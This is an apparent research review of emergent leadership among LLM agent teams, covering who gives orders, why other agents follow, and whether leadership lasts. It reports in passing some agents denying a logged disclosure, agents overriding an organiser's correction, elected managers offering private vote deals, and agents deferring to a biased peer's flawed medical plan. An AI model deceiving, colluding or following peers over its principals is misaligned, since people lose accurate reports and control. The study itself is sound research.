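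Within another five minutes, agent_2 was making rules, warning the team against raising one of the source's coordinates because a test there had scored only 5.7. But agent_0 and agent_1 disagreed about how quickly the score fell in that direction. At 1.82 hours, agent_2 announced that there would be exactly one more test, which it would run itself. It also stated what result would prove agent_0 right and require agent_1 to drop the idea. The result arrived about seven minutes later, and agent_2 declared the direction closed for everyone.

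By the third hour, the team was following a narrow ridge of good scores, and each result helped it choose what to try next. One agent alone could test a point only every two minutes. Five agents taking turns could in principle test one every 24 seconds, so agent_2 organised a relay. In one post, it told agent_3 to submit its numbers immediately and assigned the next three points to agent_4, agent_1 and agent_0. Four minutes later, agent_2 replaced the whole queue in response to a new result.

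The other agents went along with this. Before the relay post, agent_3 had already accepted a slot that agent_2 had reassigned to it. When a test contradicted its explanation of the scores, agent_1 withdrew the explanation and wrote that agent_2's approach had been right. Since agents can report work they haven't done, Wang and colleagues compared the posts with the judge's log. Every relay result that a teammate reported matched a real submission made 0.8 to 2.2 minutes before the post.

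agent_2 gave the most forceful order at 4.84 hours, just after agent_4 had wasted a slot by submitting the same numbers as agent_2. agent_2 announced that it would continue the main line of search alone and told agent_4 to hold. agent_4 opened the post within about three minutes and agreed to make no submissions on that line. About fifty minutes after the order, agent_2 also took over the step that agent_4 had been waiting to try and told it to stand by, and agent_4 agreed again.

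The judge's log shows that agent_4 did slow down. Its submissions fell from 9.1 per 20 minutes to 4.0 during the fifty-minute hold, and were back to 8.3 between hours six and seven. The two-minute limit allows ten submissions in 20 minutes, so agent_4 had been submitting at nearly the maximum rate before the hold. The submissions it made during the hold were not necessarily disobedient, because it had said it would keep resubmitting each new best answer.

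agent_2's coordinating posts ran from about 1.6 to 6.7 hours, which is less than half of the twelve-hour run. So when Wang and colleagues write that one agent gave most of the instructions for the whole run, they apparently mean most of the run's total, and the agent need not have led at every stage. The team finished with a score of 73.05, fourth among the ten five-agent teams on this task.

### Could 31 of 56 be luck?

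agent_2 wrote 31 of the 56 instructions. If each instruction had been equally likely to come from any of the five agents, independently of the rest, an agent would have written 56/5 = 11.2 on average, with a standard deviation of √(56 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 3.0. agent_2's total is 6.6 standard deviations above that average, and the chance that a given agent would write 31 or more is about 1 in 180 million.

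That probability is misleading because Wang and colleagues chose the run for its dominant agent. A run with 56 instructions could qualify only if one agent had written at least 29 of them, so 31 is close to the lowest number they could have found. Any run chosen this way would look very improbable under the equal-shares assumption if you ignored how many runs there were to choose from.

One correction is to count every agent that could have stood out. If all 149 runs with enough instructions had five agents and 56 instructions each, there would be 149 × 5 = 745 candidates. The chance that at least one of them would reach 31 is about 745 in 180 million, or 1 in 240,000. That is still tiny, so searching through many runs doesn't explain the result by itself.

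But the instructions aren't independent, because one post can contain several. The relay post gave jobs to four agents. Suppose that all 56 instructions came in 14 posts of four, and that each post was equally likely to come from any of the agents. A given agent would then have about a 0.24% chance of writing eight or more posts. Among 745 candidates, we would expect about 1.8 to do so by chance. With this much bunching, a run like agent_2's would not be surprising.

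Some of the imbalance in the typical runs could also be due to chance. If five agents shared 56 instructions at random, the agent that wrote the most would write about 15 on average, or 27%. With only eight instructions, its average share would be about 40%. So an agent that writes a third of the instructions, more than any other, may be no more inclined to lead than its teammates.

The evidence that agent_2 led this run is in the orders and how the other agents responded to them. Agent_4, for example, cut its submissions by more than half when told to hold, which luck in who happens to post doesn't explain. The 55% share adds little to this evidence. A fairer statistical test would find the agent that gave the most instructions in the first three hours of each of the 149 runs, then measure its share in the remaining nine hours, so that the instructions being counted played no part in choosing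 the agent. The test would still have to count a post with four assignments as one event.

### Other models and mixed teams

The 0.7% comes from one small model on eleven tasks, and nobody has repeated the count on another model. Wang and colleagues also read 40 forum runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but they don't report how many had a leader. Finding none would prove little, because at a rate of 0.7% there is a 75% chance of seeing no leader in 40 runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 420 runs.

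For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the closest evidence comes from Destefanis and Aste, who recorded 1,902 runs on programming tasks. They looked for channels between two agents that carried far more messages than they would if messages were spread evenly. In eight-agent teams, they found none among 1,170 channels on one task and two among 1,077 on another, so no agent had become a hub. This fits with leaders being rare, but the measure doesn't account for what the messages contain, so an agent could give every order in a team without sending or receiving an unusual number of messages. On one of the tasks, two batches of runs with the same model and prompts differed considerably in how fast messaging grew with team size, so repeating the count with the same model might produce a different rate.

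In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) read the most successful runs by teams of Claude and GPT agents without assigned roles. In one run, the agents had to pack irregular pieces into a small rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible, a second rebuilt the idea from the message and made it work much better, and a third extended it to the walls of the rectangle. A different agent took the initiative at each step, and nobody seems to have assigned the steps. But the prompt had asked the agents to pursue different approaches, which leaves less for a leader to do, and the researchers were looking for discoveries rather than for agents giving each other orders.

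*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate. It gave each agent part of the data for a calculation and found an emergent leader in 22 to 28% of runs, depending on the type of task. It counts an agent as a leader if it receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. An agent could meet that definition by collecting data, without ever telling the others what to do. Some of the prompts also suggested a coordinator, with wording such as "Can you identify a leader to collect and compare results?" The researchers did not assign the role to a particular agent in advance, but the idea of having a leader came from them.

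The threshold also makes a big difference. In a five-agent team, an agent that writes a third of the instructions writes 1.67 times the average. If Wang and colleagues had used a threshold of 1.5 for instructions, they would have counted a leader in many ordinary five-agent teams. Quite similar behaviour could produce a rate of 25% under one definition and 0.7% under another.

Mixed-model teams might produce leaders more often, since their agents differ from the start. In the chats that El Kandoussi studied, the average similarity between agents' behaviour profiles was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups using one model, where 1 means that agents show the same behaviours in the same proportions. A model that is more inclined to assign tasks could end up in charge run after run. But when the agents could see which models the others were, their profiles became more alike, they assigned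 fewer tasks, and no model came to dominate.

Other agents also have to go along with a leader, and mixing models may make that harder. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams of copies of a single model. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The benchmark didn't count leaders, and the AI Village is one long history, so neither gives a rate. There is no good estimate yet of how often a leader emerges in a mixed team, and 0.7% could be too high or too low.

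## Checking that the others follow, and why they do

A count of orders describes only the agent that gives them. Another agent that does what it was told may be following the sender, or it may have been about to do the same thing anyway. Four checks help tell following from coincidence, and they apply separately to each order and each recipient.

1. **The addressee read the message.** A forum's reading record shows this directly. If the software adds recent chat to every prompt, the message reached the agent, though perhaps among dozens of others.
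2. **It acted afterwards**, within a time limit that suits the speed of these agents.
3. **It cited the message**, by number, by the sender's name, or by repeating details it could have got nowhere else.
4. **It had not already planned the action.** Its earlier posts and notes don't mention it or, better, the agent doesn't do it in a replay without the order.

An action that fails either of the first two checks can't be following. A citation is weaker evidence, because an agent can follow silently or give credit out of politeness. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' reports of who was responsible for a joint decision had little connection with how much they had compromised. So a phrase like "per your plan" mainly helps find the message to check. The fourth check is the hardest. An order to stop also needs a baseline of the agent's earlier activity, since an idle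 agent will seem to obey it. The hold order in the groundwater run passes because agent_4 had been submitting at nearly full speed before it.

A pricing experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the checks work. In each of ten rounds, three seller agents posted a price and a short message, and the cheapest seller got the sale. In one run, which the paper describes as having a leader and followers, the price rose from 12 to 15. Seller A3 raised its price to 15 in round 9. In round 10 the other two did the same, and A1 wrote that it was "matching the higher price". A1 therefore passes the first three checks. The fourth is unresolved, because in another run all three sellers charged 15 from the start, so they might have ended up there without A3. A3 also didn't tell anyone what to charge, so it wasn't an emergent leader even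 if the others did follow it.

In the first round of the run that started at 15, A1 suggested keeping prices reasonable, and A2 and A3 both wrote "I agree". Huang and colleagues describe them as following A1. But under the experiment's rules, all three sellers wrote their messages at the same time, so A2 and A3 could not have read A1's. Either the software let the sellers speak in turn, or A2 and A3 wrote "I agree" without having seen a message to agree with.

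### Treating a teammate's message as an instruction

Developers train models to follow instructions and to rank them when they conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual ranking, from highest to lowest: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the conversation history, and the output of tools. The ranking has no separate place for teammates. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current methods give all instructions in the same type of message equal privilege, so the rank of a teammate's order may depend on how the harness delivers it. If the harness puts the team chat in the user's message, the order has a user's authority, but if the agent reads the order in a forum post it opened with a tool, the order ranks last. An agent can still obey a low-ranked order, because the ranking only settles conflicts,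 and an order to test certain coordinates doesn't conflict with anything the researchers asked for.

Agents can follow a user's instruction even when it conflicts with their main goal. Huang and colleagues gave a team of three trading agents the main goal of protecting a user's money and the user's order never to sell a certain stock. The company's boss then resigned over an accounting scandal, and the stock fell from $100 to $55. In four of six runs, the team never sold.

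The speaker seems to matter as well as the argument. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presented models with the same counter-argument either as a user's objection to their answer or side by side with that answer for them to judge. Models often identified the right answer in the side-by-side version but behaved differently when a user objected. However, the two versions differed in format as well as speaker.

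Some developers write the difference between a leader and a peer into the prompt. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), one prompt makes the agent a helper that must complete the task "delegated by the lead" and stay within its scope. An optional addition describes other agents' work as possible "context, evidence, or constraints". A worker that obeys its lead under this prompt is also following the developers' instructions.

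But models don't apply such rankings reliably. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models failed to keep stable priorities when users with different levels of authority wanted conflicting things. Agents in the AI Village have also put their own group's judgement above the organisers'. Kozobarich describes a game in which the agents voted out one called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an organiser explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had "falsely" claimed to have platform issues.

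None of these experiments sent agents the same order from a peer, a user and a named leader, which would be the direct test.

### Going along with the group

Agents may also follow because they tend to agree with their peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from six invented peers and let them answer again. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%, although the peers offered no reasons. The rate rose from 4% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 18% for Gemma-2-9B.

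Models are harder to sway on questions they can answer well. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the models that reliably solved the tasks gave in to the group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's line-length experiments. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Research reviewed in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found more conformity when unanimous peers sounded confident. Other agents may therefore be more likely to follow one that gives firm orders on a hard problem.

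Kozobarich observed something similar in the Village, where agreement among several agents "begins to feel like evidence". In another part of the game, agents secretly rolled a die each day, and any that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the team's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, but Sonnet denied revealing anything, even after Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs with timestamps. Some of the others couldn't find the message and began to doubt the logs. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The agents could have settled this by looking at the record, but they gave more weight to what the others seemed to believe.

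Agreeableness is a problematic explanation of leadership because a new leader starts as a minority of one. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had groups of 20 agents discuss a policy that 16 of them had been prompted to oppose privately. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of these opponents publicly supported the policy or made neutral statements about it. Their prompts also said that they wanted to fit in and hinted that everyone else approved, but without these additions the range was still 52 to 92%. The agents then saw a message that opposed the policy and asked whether anyone else had doubts. With seven of the eight models, this set off a wave of open opposition in at most 26% of the discussions, even though most of the agents had been given the same opinion as the message.

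An agent with the final say is still subject to this pressure. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a moderator listened to ten agents argue over how to repair a phone and then decided. The moderator switched sides in seven of eight runs when most of the ten opposed its initial preference, and in two of eight when most shared it. So agreeableness can help a plan spread once a few agents have accepted it, though it doesn't explain well why the first agent accepts it. It may also be one reason nobody voted out Fine-Tuned Leader.

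### What a label can do

Huang and colleagues' medical experiment produced the most dramatic result on labels. Five agents handled a case one after another. The first added risk scores, and the second applied the treatment guidelines and recommended the correct option, Plan A. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a flawed Plan B. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and anything else that would rule out a treatment, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

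The researchers varied only what they told the last two agents about the clinician. When the prompts didn't mention its authority, both agents supported Plan A in all ten runs. When the prompts emphasised that the clinician was highly experienced, both agents wrongly supported Plan B in all ten runs, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong. If this emphasis had made no difference, the chance of all ten errors occurring in those ten runs would be 1 in 184,756.

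In one published excerpt about a patient with severe pneumonia, the final agent acknowledges that the guidelines favour a combination of drugs, but recommends the clinician's plan of a single antibiotic, citing "my clinical gestalt" and "my experience". So a line about one agent's experience, placed in the other agents' prompts, can outweigh better evidence in the same conversation. Ten runs are too few to call the effect certain, though. Even if the runs were independent, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and zero out of ten with one as high as 31%. Both conditions also used the same clinical inputs, so the effect might be weaker if the wrong plan were less plausible.

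The experiment is weaker evidence about leaders without a label. The clinician had the same role and biases in both conditions, so any authority its writing conveyed wasn't enough on its own to persuade the other agents. But it had only one turn to speak, and the correct plan had already been proposed. An emergent leader can build up a record over hours, often on a problem nobody has solved yet. The label also came from the researchers' prompt, and the agents may have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted. An agent that appoints itself can't add a label to its teammates' prompts. A useful extra condition would have the clinician announce its own experience, with no mention of it in the prompts.

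Other experiments find much smaller effects. When Qu and colleagues gave one of six divided peers a title such as "team leader", the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 20.6%, far less than when all the peers agreed on a wrong answer. YS varied who endorsed the policy, from weak signals among peers to orders from the top, and found no significant difference in conformity.

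A label may also work by changing how the agent that has it behaves. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss which of two texts was better. In one experiment they kept the conversation word for word and changed only the second speaker's role. With GPT-4o, the second agent agreed with the first one's opening verdict on 91% of the examples in one dataset when both were "General Public", and on 70% when the second was "Leader". With DeepSeek R1, agreement fell from 94% to 81%, but by the fourth turn the first agent had adopted the second one's verdict in at least 96% of cases, whichever label the second had. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents with authoritative roles hold their positions while the others are flexible. If so, an agent without a title might gain followers just by refusing to change its mind.

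### Saving effort and looking for work

Following can also be useful. In the groundwater runs, a teammate that accepted its place in agent_2's relay was less likely to waste a submission on numbers another agent was trying. This is consistent with all five runs with a dominant agent being on that task. Usefulness doesn't explain the medical experiment, where the correct plan was already written and switching to the clinician's plan saved no work. If agents followed only when it was useful, they would also ignore orders to repeat a finished test. Researchers could check this in existing logs.

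Having nothing to do might make an agent readier to take orders, but it isn't enough to make it a follower, since idle agents may also find their own work or do nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the Village chat for its next assignment, but its goal that week was to follow the leader, which may explain the search. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which a packer lost points while it waited for a picker to bring items. The packer began doing the picker's job itself in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed in its own role in all ten with GPT-4o-mini. Kozobarich describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promising to make progress, then quitting 80 minutes early.

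### Refusing, and agreeing without acting

When an agent openly refuses an order, the leader can give the task to someone else. Passive non-compliance is harder to notice, because the agent ignores the order or accepts it and then does something else. The gap between public and private opinions in YS's experiment is a reason to expect passive non-compliance, since an agent may endorse a plan that its own instructions give it reasons to oppose.

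Low uptake doesn't necessarily mean that agents are unwilling to follow. If an agent issues 20 directives and its teammates carry out ten, uptake is 50%. But if the teammates never opened six of the others and tried but failed to carry out two more, they could have followed only 12, and they followed ten of those, or 83%. The remaining two are worth reading closely to see whether the teammate refused, agreed and did nothing, or never answered.

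### Which explanation fits best?

The best explanation for why orders work seems to be that agents are generally ready to do what a message asks. Agents in the Village carried out more than 80% of requests even from agents that weren't leading anyone, without a title or a majority behind each request. Saving effort probably helps explain why one agent kept giving orders for hours on the groundwater task. Labels can have a very large effect, but agent_2 had no label. These conclusions are tentative because they come from comparing different models on different tasks.

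A better experiment would stop a team just before an agent reads an order, then replay that moment many times with different versions of the message or the situation.

| Possible reason for following | What to change in the replay | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions | Keep the information but remove the instruction to act | Fewer agents act |
| Deferring to a source or title | Attribute the same order to a peer, a user or a named leader | More agents obey the user or the leader |
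| Agreeing with the group | Add replies from teammates accepting the plan | More agents obey |
| Saving effort | Order a test that a teammate has visibly finished | Few agents obey |
| Looking for work | Deliver the order while the agent is busy, or just after it finishes a task | More agents obey when free |

The number of replays depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in uptake from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

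n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

replays. For a drop from 80% to 60%, that is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 78. Replaying a single order would show only why agents follow that order, so the experiment should include orders from many runs.

The order to repeat a finished test is probably the most informative, especially when it comes from a peer without a title and nobody else has endorsed it. If a busy agent repeats the test anyway, plain obedience would be the most likely explanation left, because the agent isn't saving effort, joining a majority, deferring to a title or looking for work.

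When researchers test titles in a live team, a title may also make the leader more stubborn. They can avoid this by telling everyone except the leader who holds the title. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) included such a condition in a game about keeping a Martian port alive. The other players were told who the leader was, but they didn't know that the leader hadn't been told.

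## Testing whether leadership lasts

Leadership is stable if knowing who led in one period helps predict who will lead in the next. Agent_2 led the groundwater search for about five hours, but the run had no second day, so we can't tell whether it would have led again.

The best period for measuring whether a leader keeps the lead depends on the setting. A day suits agents that work in daily sessions, and a term of office suits a game with regular elections. An agent with a 90% chance of keeping the lead from each day to the next has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of keeping it for five more days, so daily and weekly figures can't be compared without converting one of them.

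### Three measures and a five-day example

The retention rate estimates the chance that today's leader will also lead tomorrow. It is the share of pairs of consecutive days in which the same agent led on both days.

The rank correlation compares the order of the whole team on two days. Researchers rank the n agents by directive share on each day, take the difference d between each agent's two ranks, and calculate Spearman's coefficient:

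ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the order is the same on both days and −1 if it is reversed.

The number of leader changes per run is the easiest of the three measures to interpret. Longer runs have more chances for a change, so comparing them with shorter ones requires dividing the count by the number of day pairs. All three measures work better with followed directives than with all directives.

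In this invented example, four agents work together for a week. The table gives each agent's share of the team's followed directives.

| Agent | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A leads every day except Thursday, when B does. The leader stays the same in two of the four pairs of consecutive days and changes in the other two, so the retention rate is 50%. The order is identical from Monday to Wednesday, which gives ρ = 1 for the first two pairs. On Thursday A falls two places, B and C each rise one, and D stays last, so Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Those moves reverse on Friday, so ρ is 0.4 again. The average ρ across the four pairs is 0.7.

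The retention rate is only 50%, even though A led on four days out of five, because A lost the lead on Thursday and regained it on Friday, which counts as two changes. If B had also led on Friday, the rate would have been 75%, although A would not have regained the lead. It helps to find out why A lost the lead on Thursday. If a technical fault took it offline, its return to the lead on Friday is evidence that its position was stable.

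A week is also too short to rule out luck. If each agent were equally likely to lead on any day, 26% of weeks would have a retention rate of at least 50%, and in one week out of 16 some agent would lead on four or more days.

Both measures can mislead in other ways. In a team of ten, ρ is still 0.99 when the top two agents swap places, because the other eight haven't moved. The retention rate can miss lasting control by two agents who take turns as leader. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents elected a planner every year to set their taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept control by repeatedly electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

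### What carries a position into the next session

Agents start each session from their notes, so a leader can lose its position between sessions. Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2 in the AI Village: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." Agent A will probably keep its position if three teammates have "A plans our tests" in their memory files, but if only A's own file contains that line, A may go on giving orders that nobody carries out.

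In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) tested how much lasting arrangements depend on memory. Five coding agents worked on separate programs but shared one machine for running code. They bid credits for time on it, could negotiate in private, and did up to four tasks in a row. With memory, agents running on GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of negotiation rounds and exchanged favours over time in 18%. Without memory, they did neither. Agents without memory couldn't return favours they had forgotten, but they could still have promised future ones, and they didn't. The agents bargained as equals, so the experiment shows that agreements need memory but only suggests the same for leadership.

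One agent in these experiments proposed breaking ties by task number. Another agent later applied this rule, calling it "the board's established tie-break" without mentioning who had suggested it. Agents can keep following a leader's rules after they stop following the leader, so a test of persistence should check whether they carry out its new orders, not only its old ones.

Leadership can also last in ways that depend less on each agent's own notes. A shared plan can have A's name at the top, and a newcomer can learn whom to follow from a handover note. Agents don't need to remember a title in the prompt, because the harness repeats it at every step. Elections can renew a position before it fades, as DeepSeek-V3.2's re-election did in the Village.

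### What ends it

Leadership can end when an agent shortens its memory file and drops the line about who is in charge. It can also end when the leader runs out of resources. Kumar and colleagues gave one agent 1,500 credits and the others 1,000. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent won first place in the queue in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its credits, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. An equal share among five agents would be 20%. With some other models, the advantage lasted longer.

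A new task can change how agents divide their work, even if the agents and their memories stay the same. In five of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer in Huang and colleagues' warehouse simulation kept to its own job during the first task but started doing the picker's job during the second. A new goal could affect a leader in the same way, since the other agents may no longer need what it was organising. Replacing the leader's model, or moving the leader to another team, removes that leader from the group.

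*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident among about 1,200 agents. It reports that one unappointed agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that work traceable to it reached 9 of 30 sampled agents. But coordination faded as the coordinators' runs ended.

A count of leader changes doesn't distinguish an agent that lost its followers from one whose run stopped, so the reason for each change is worth recording.

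### The Hierarchical Game

The most detailed study of how long an agent stays in charge is about elected managers. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, started from a public goods game, a standard economics experiment on cooperation. Each of five agents receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent that contributes c tokens ends the round with

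20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 5

A contributed token returns only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. But if all five give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

In the Hierarchical Game, one agent is also the manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishing other agents and up to 10 on rewarding them. Each token spent takes three tokens from another agent or gives it three.

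In the version with elections, the agents vote every five rounds. The manager defends its record, and the candidates give speeches and can offer individual voters deals in private messages. Each agent has one vote and can vote for itself, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A run lasts 20 rounds, and every prompt includes the full history of the game, so the runs don't test whether a manager would keep its position after a loss of memory.

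Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in single-model and mixed groups. They report that Grok agents contributed in 16% of their turns on their own and in 100% once they had a manager that could punish them. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95% in another of their experiments, so most of the improvement may have come from the messages.

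In the groups with a single model, the first elected manager won every later election. The mixed groups changed managers only four times, each time between Claude and Grok.

| Groups | Elections | Changes of manager | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents on one model | 27 | 0 | 100% |
| Agents on different models | 48 | 4 | 92% |

Seyedin and colleagues write that managers in single-model groups stay in power indefinitely. In a game of 20 rounds, that means surviving three or four votes. The 27 elections would fit into seven to nine runs. Elections within a run aren't independent, because the agents vote on much the same history each time.

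The difference between the two kinds of group could also be luck. If the four changes had been distributed at random among the 75 elections, there would have been a 16% chance of all four occurring in mixed groups. The data show more clearly that managers rarely lose. They kept their position in 71 of 75 elections (95%), whereas a random choice among five agents would have kept them in 20%.

Paying the manager 5 extra tokens per round encouraged private deals. Without a salary, Claude made 20.0 deal offers per 100 turns and Qwen made 12.0, while the other models made none. With a salary, Qwen made 26.0 and Claude made 23.8. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2, and only GPT-4o still made none.

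These figures are rough because nobody checked the labels on the private messages against human judgement. In one example labelled as a deal, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same, which has nothing to do with votes. The deals also seem too unreliable to explain why managers stayed in office, since agents kept only 18% of those that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to outcome.

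### Loyalty, inertia or identical reasoning?

A preference for one's own model doesn't explain the single-model results. If all five agents run on Claude, a voter that prefers Claude has no reason to choose the manager over a challenger. The agents in the standard version also didn't know which models the others ran on, and telling them didn't change cooperation.

Such loyalty also appeared in an election game from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where agents knew one another's model families. One GPT agent urged another to help "present a unified Gpt front", and another agent objected that a leader needed broader support. This kind of loyalty could keep a leader in power in a mixed group where one family has a majority.

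Identical reasoning seems a more promising explanation, since five copies of a model that read nearly the same history may well reach the same conclusion. But then we would expect the votes to be unanimous, and they were spread over several candidates. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the challengers split the opposition vote. A split explains how a manager can win with two votes out of five, but not why the manager so often gets a second vote when no challenger does.

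Agents that reason identically could still split their votes if each concludes that it should vote for itself. All five candidates would then start with one vote, and the manager would need only one other agent to switch its vote to take the lead. Counting how often agents voted for themselves would show whether this happened.

Inertia is the simplest explanation for both kinds of group. The history in every prompt shows the same agent as manager round after round, and the agents don't need a reason to keep it there. This would also explain why managers were nearly as likely to keep the role in mixed groups, where the agents presumably reason less alike.

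Keeping the manager may also be sensible, because a copy of the same model is unlikely to do the job better. Seyedin and colleagues also ran single-model groups with either a permanent manager or one that rotated every round. Averaged over the six models, agents gained 302 tokens with a permanent manager, 295 with an elected one and 299 with a rotating one, so voters had almost nothing to gain from a change.

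Groups of agents that run on the same model can shift their support when the candidates have different profiles. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, all the agents ran on one model and voted in up to six successive cycles. With GPT-4.1, prosocial candidates, who balanced their own gain against the group's, did well early on, and altruistic candidates gained support later.

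A better test would start some runs with a randomly appointed manager. If that manager wins re-election as often as an elected one, the agents are probably keeping whoever is already there. Other runs could remove the manager's title from the history before the vote. If the manager still wins, its record or its speeches must be the reason.

### How little multi-day evidence there is

Almost all of this evidence comes from runs that last less than a day. No published study seems to report how often emergent leaders in a team of agents keep that role from one day to the next, and the few longer records would need more analysis to show it.

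In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each agent kept a record of its history with every other agent, including alliances and levels of trust, which could help a leader keep its position. But none of the study's eleven measures shows who led. In two of the towns, every agent died before the end, and those running on Grok died within four days.

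Akkil and colleagues published the logs of one run per town, so an analyst could look for leaders in them. The agents in the all-Claude town made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes. The analyst could count how many of each agent's proposals passed each day, although fewer than four proposals a day is not much for ranking ten agents. The available roles also included "innovation leader", so the analyst would first have to check for planted leaders.

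Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over two million registered accounts, provides far more data. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network for each day from the comments agents left on one another's posts. They scored the agents with PageRank, which gives more credit for comments from agents with high scores. The top-scoring agents changed from day to day, and no lasting core formed.

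Their method may exaggerate the turnover. It counts every agent above the largest gap in that day's scores as a leader. Some gap is always the largest, so the method picks leaders even when the top agents are nearly level, and small random differences can then change which agents it picks. But a second test also found no established leaders. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts, and only one received valid recommendations.

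Moltbook also shows that a steep hierarchy can exist without lasting positions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that over 12 days, upvotes had a Gini coefficient of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, but the median agent was active for only 2.48 minutes. *Form Without Function* (2026) followed 53,809 of the more active agents and found that 92.7% had stopped posting before the end of a 40-day window. Any position they held would have ended when they stopped. However, these findings concern attention, and upvoting a post isn't the same as following an order.

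The AI Village's transcripts are the best record for testing whether leadership lasts. An analyst could identify the leader on each working day, then compare how often the same agent leads on the next working day when the goal continues and when it changes. New goals often start on a Monday, so a lower rate after a change could also come from the weekend break. Goals that run for two weeks or more provide a control, because they include a weekend without a new goal. If leaders usually keep their position over those weekends but lose it when the goal changes, their leadership depends on the task.

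## Testing whether the leader is the most competent agent or the most talkative

People tend to see whoever talks most as the leader, even if others in the group know more, which psychologists call the babble hypothesis. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) gives a mild version, in which speaking more makes a person seem more like a leader. In the strong version, only the quantity of talk matters, not its quality. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020, in *The Leadership Quarterly*) compared how long members of small groups spoke with how far the others regarded them as leaders. Speaking time still predicted leadership after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. They also allowed for leading causing talking, since someone who already leads has to open the meeting and hand out tasks at the end.

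*Speaking Time and Leadership* (MacLaren, 2021) describes leadership ratings as far more strongly linked to speaking time than to scores on cognitive ability and personality tests. Gender was a distant second, with men rated higher than women even after accounting for their longer speaking time. MacLaren adds that enough talk may create an impression of good leadership even when it is unhelpful. *Signaling with babble?*, a follow-up with a different group task, suggests that variation in a person's speaking time doesn't have the same effect as the amount.

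These studies measure who looks like a leader. With agents, researchers can also check whose instructions the others carry out, and whether the agent that writes the most would still have followers if it were worse at the task.

### Why talk and skill are hard to separate

In a team that mixes models, the strongest model may also write the most. If it leads, the other agents could be responding to its ability or to the volume of its messages. Speed can also confound the comparison, because a fast model can post a plan before a slower one has finished generating its own, and the other agents then react to that plan.

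A fixed turn order gives every agent the same number of messages. If four agents each speak once per round, each writes 25% of the messages, so message share can't explain why one of them leads. The agents can still differ in how much they talk, but only through the length of their messages.

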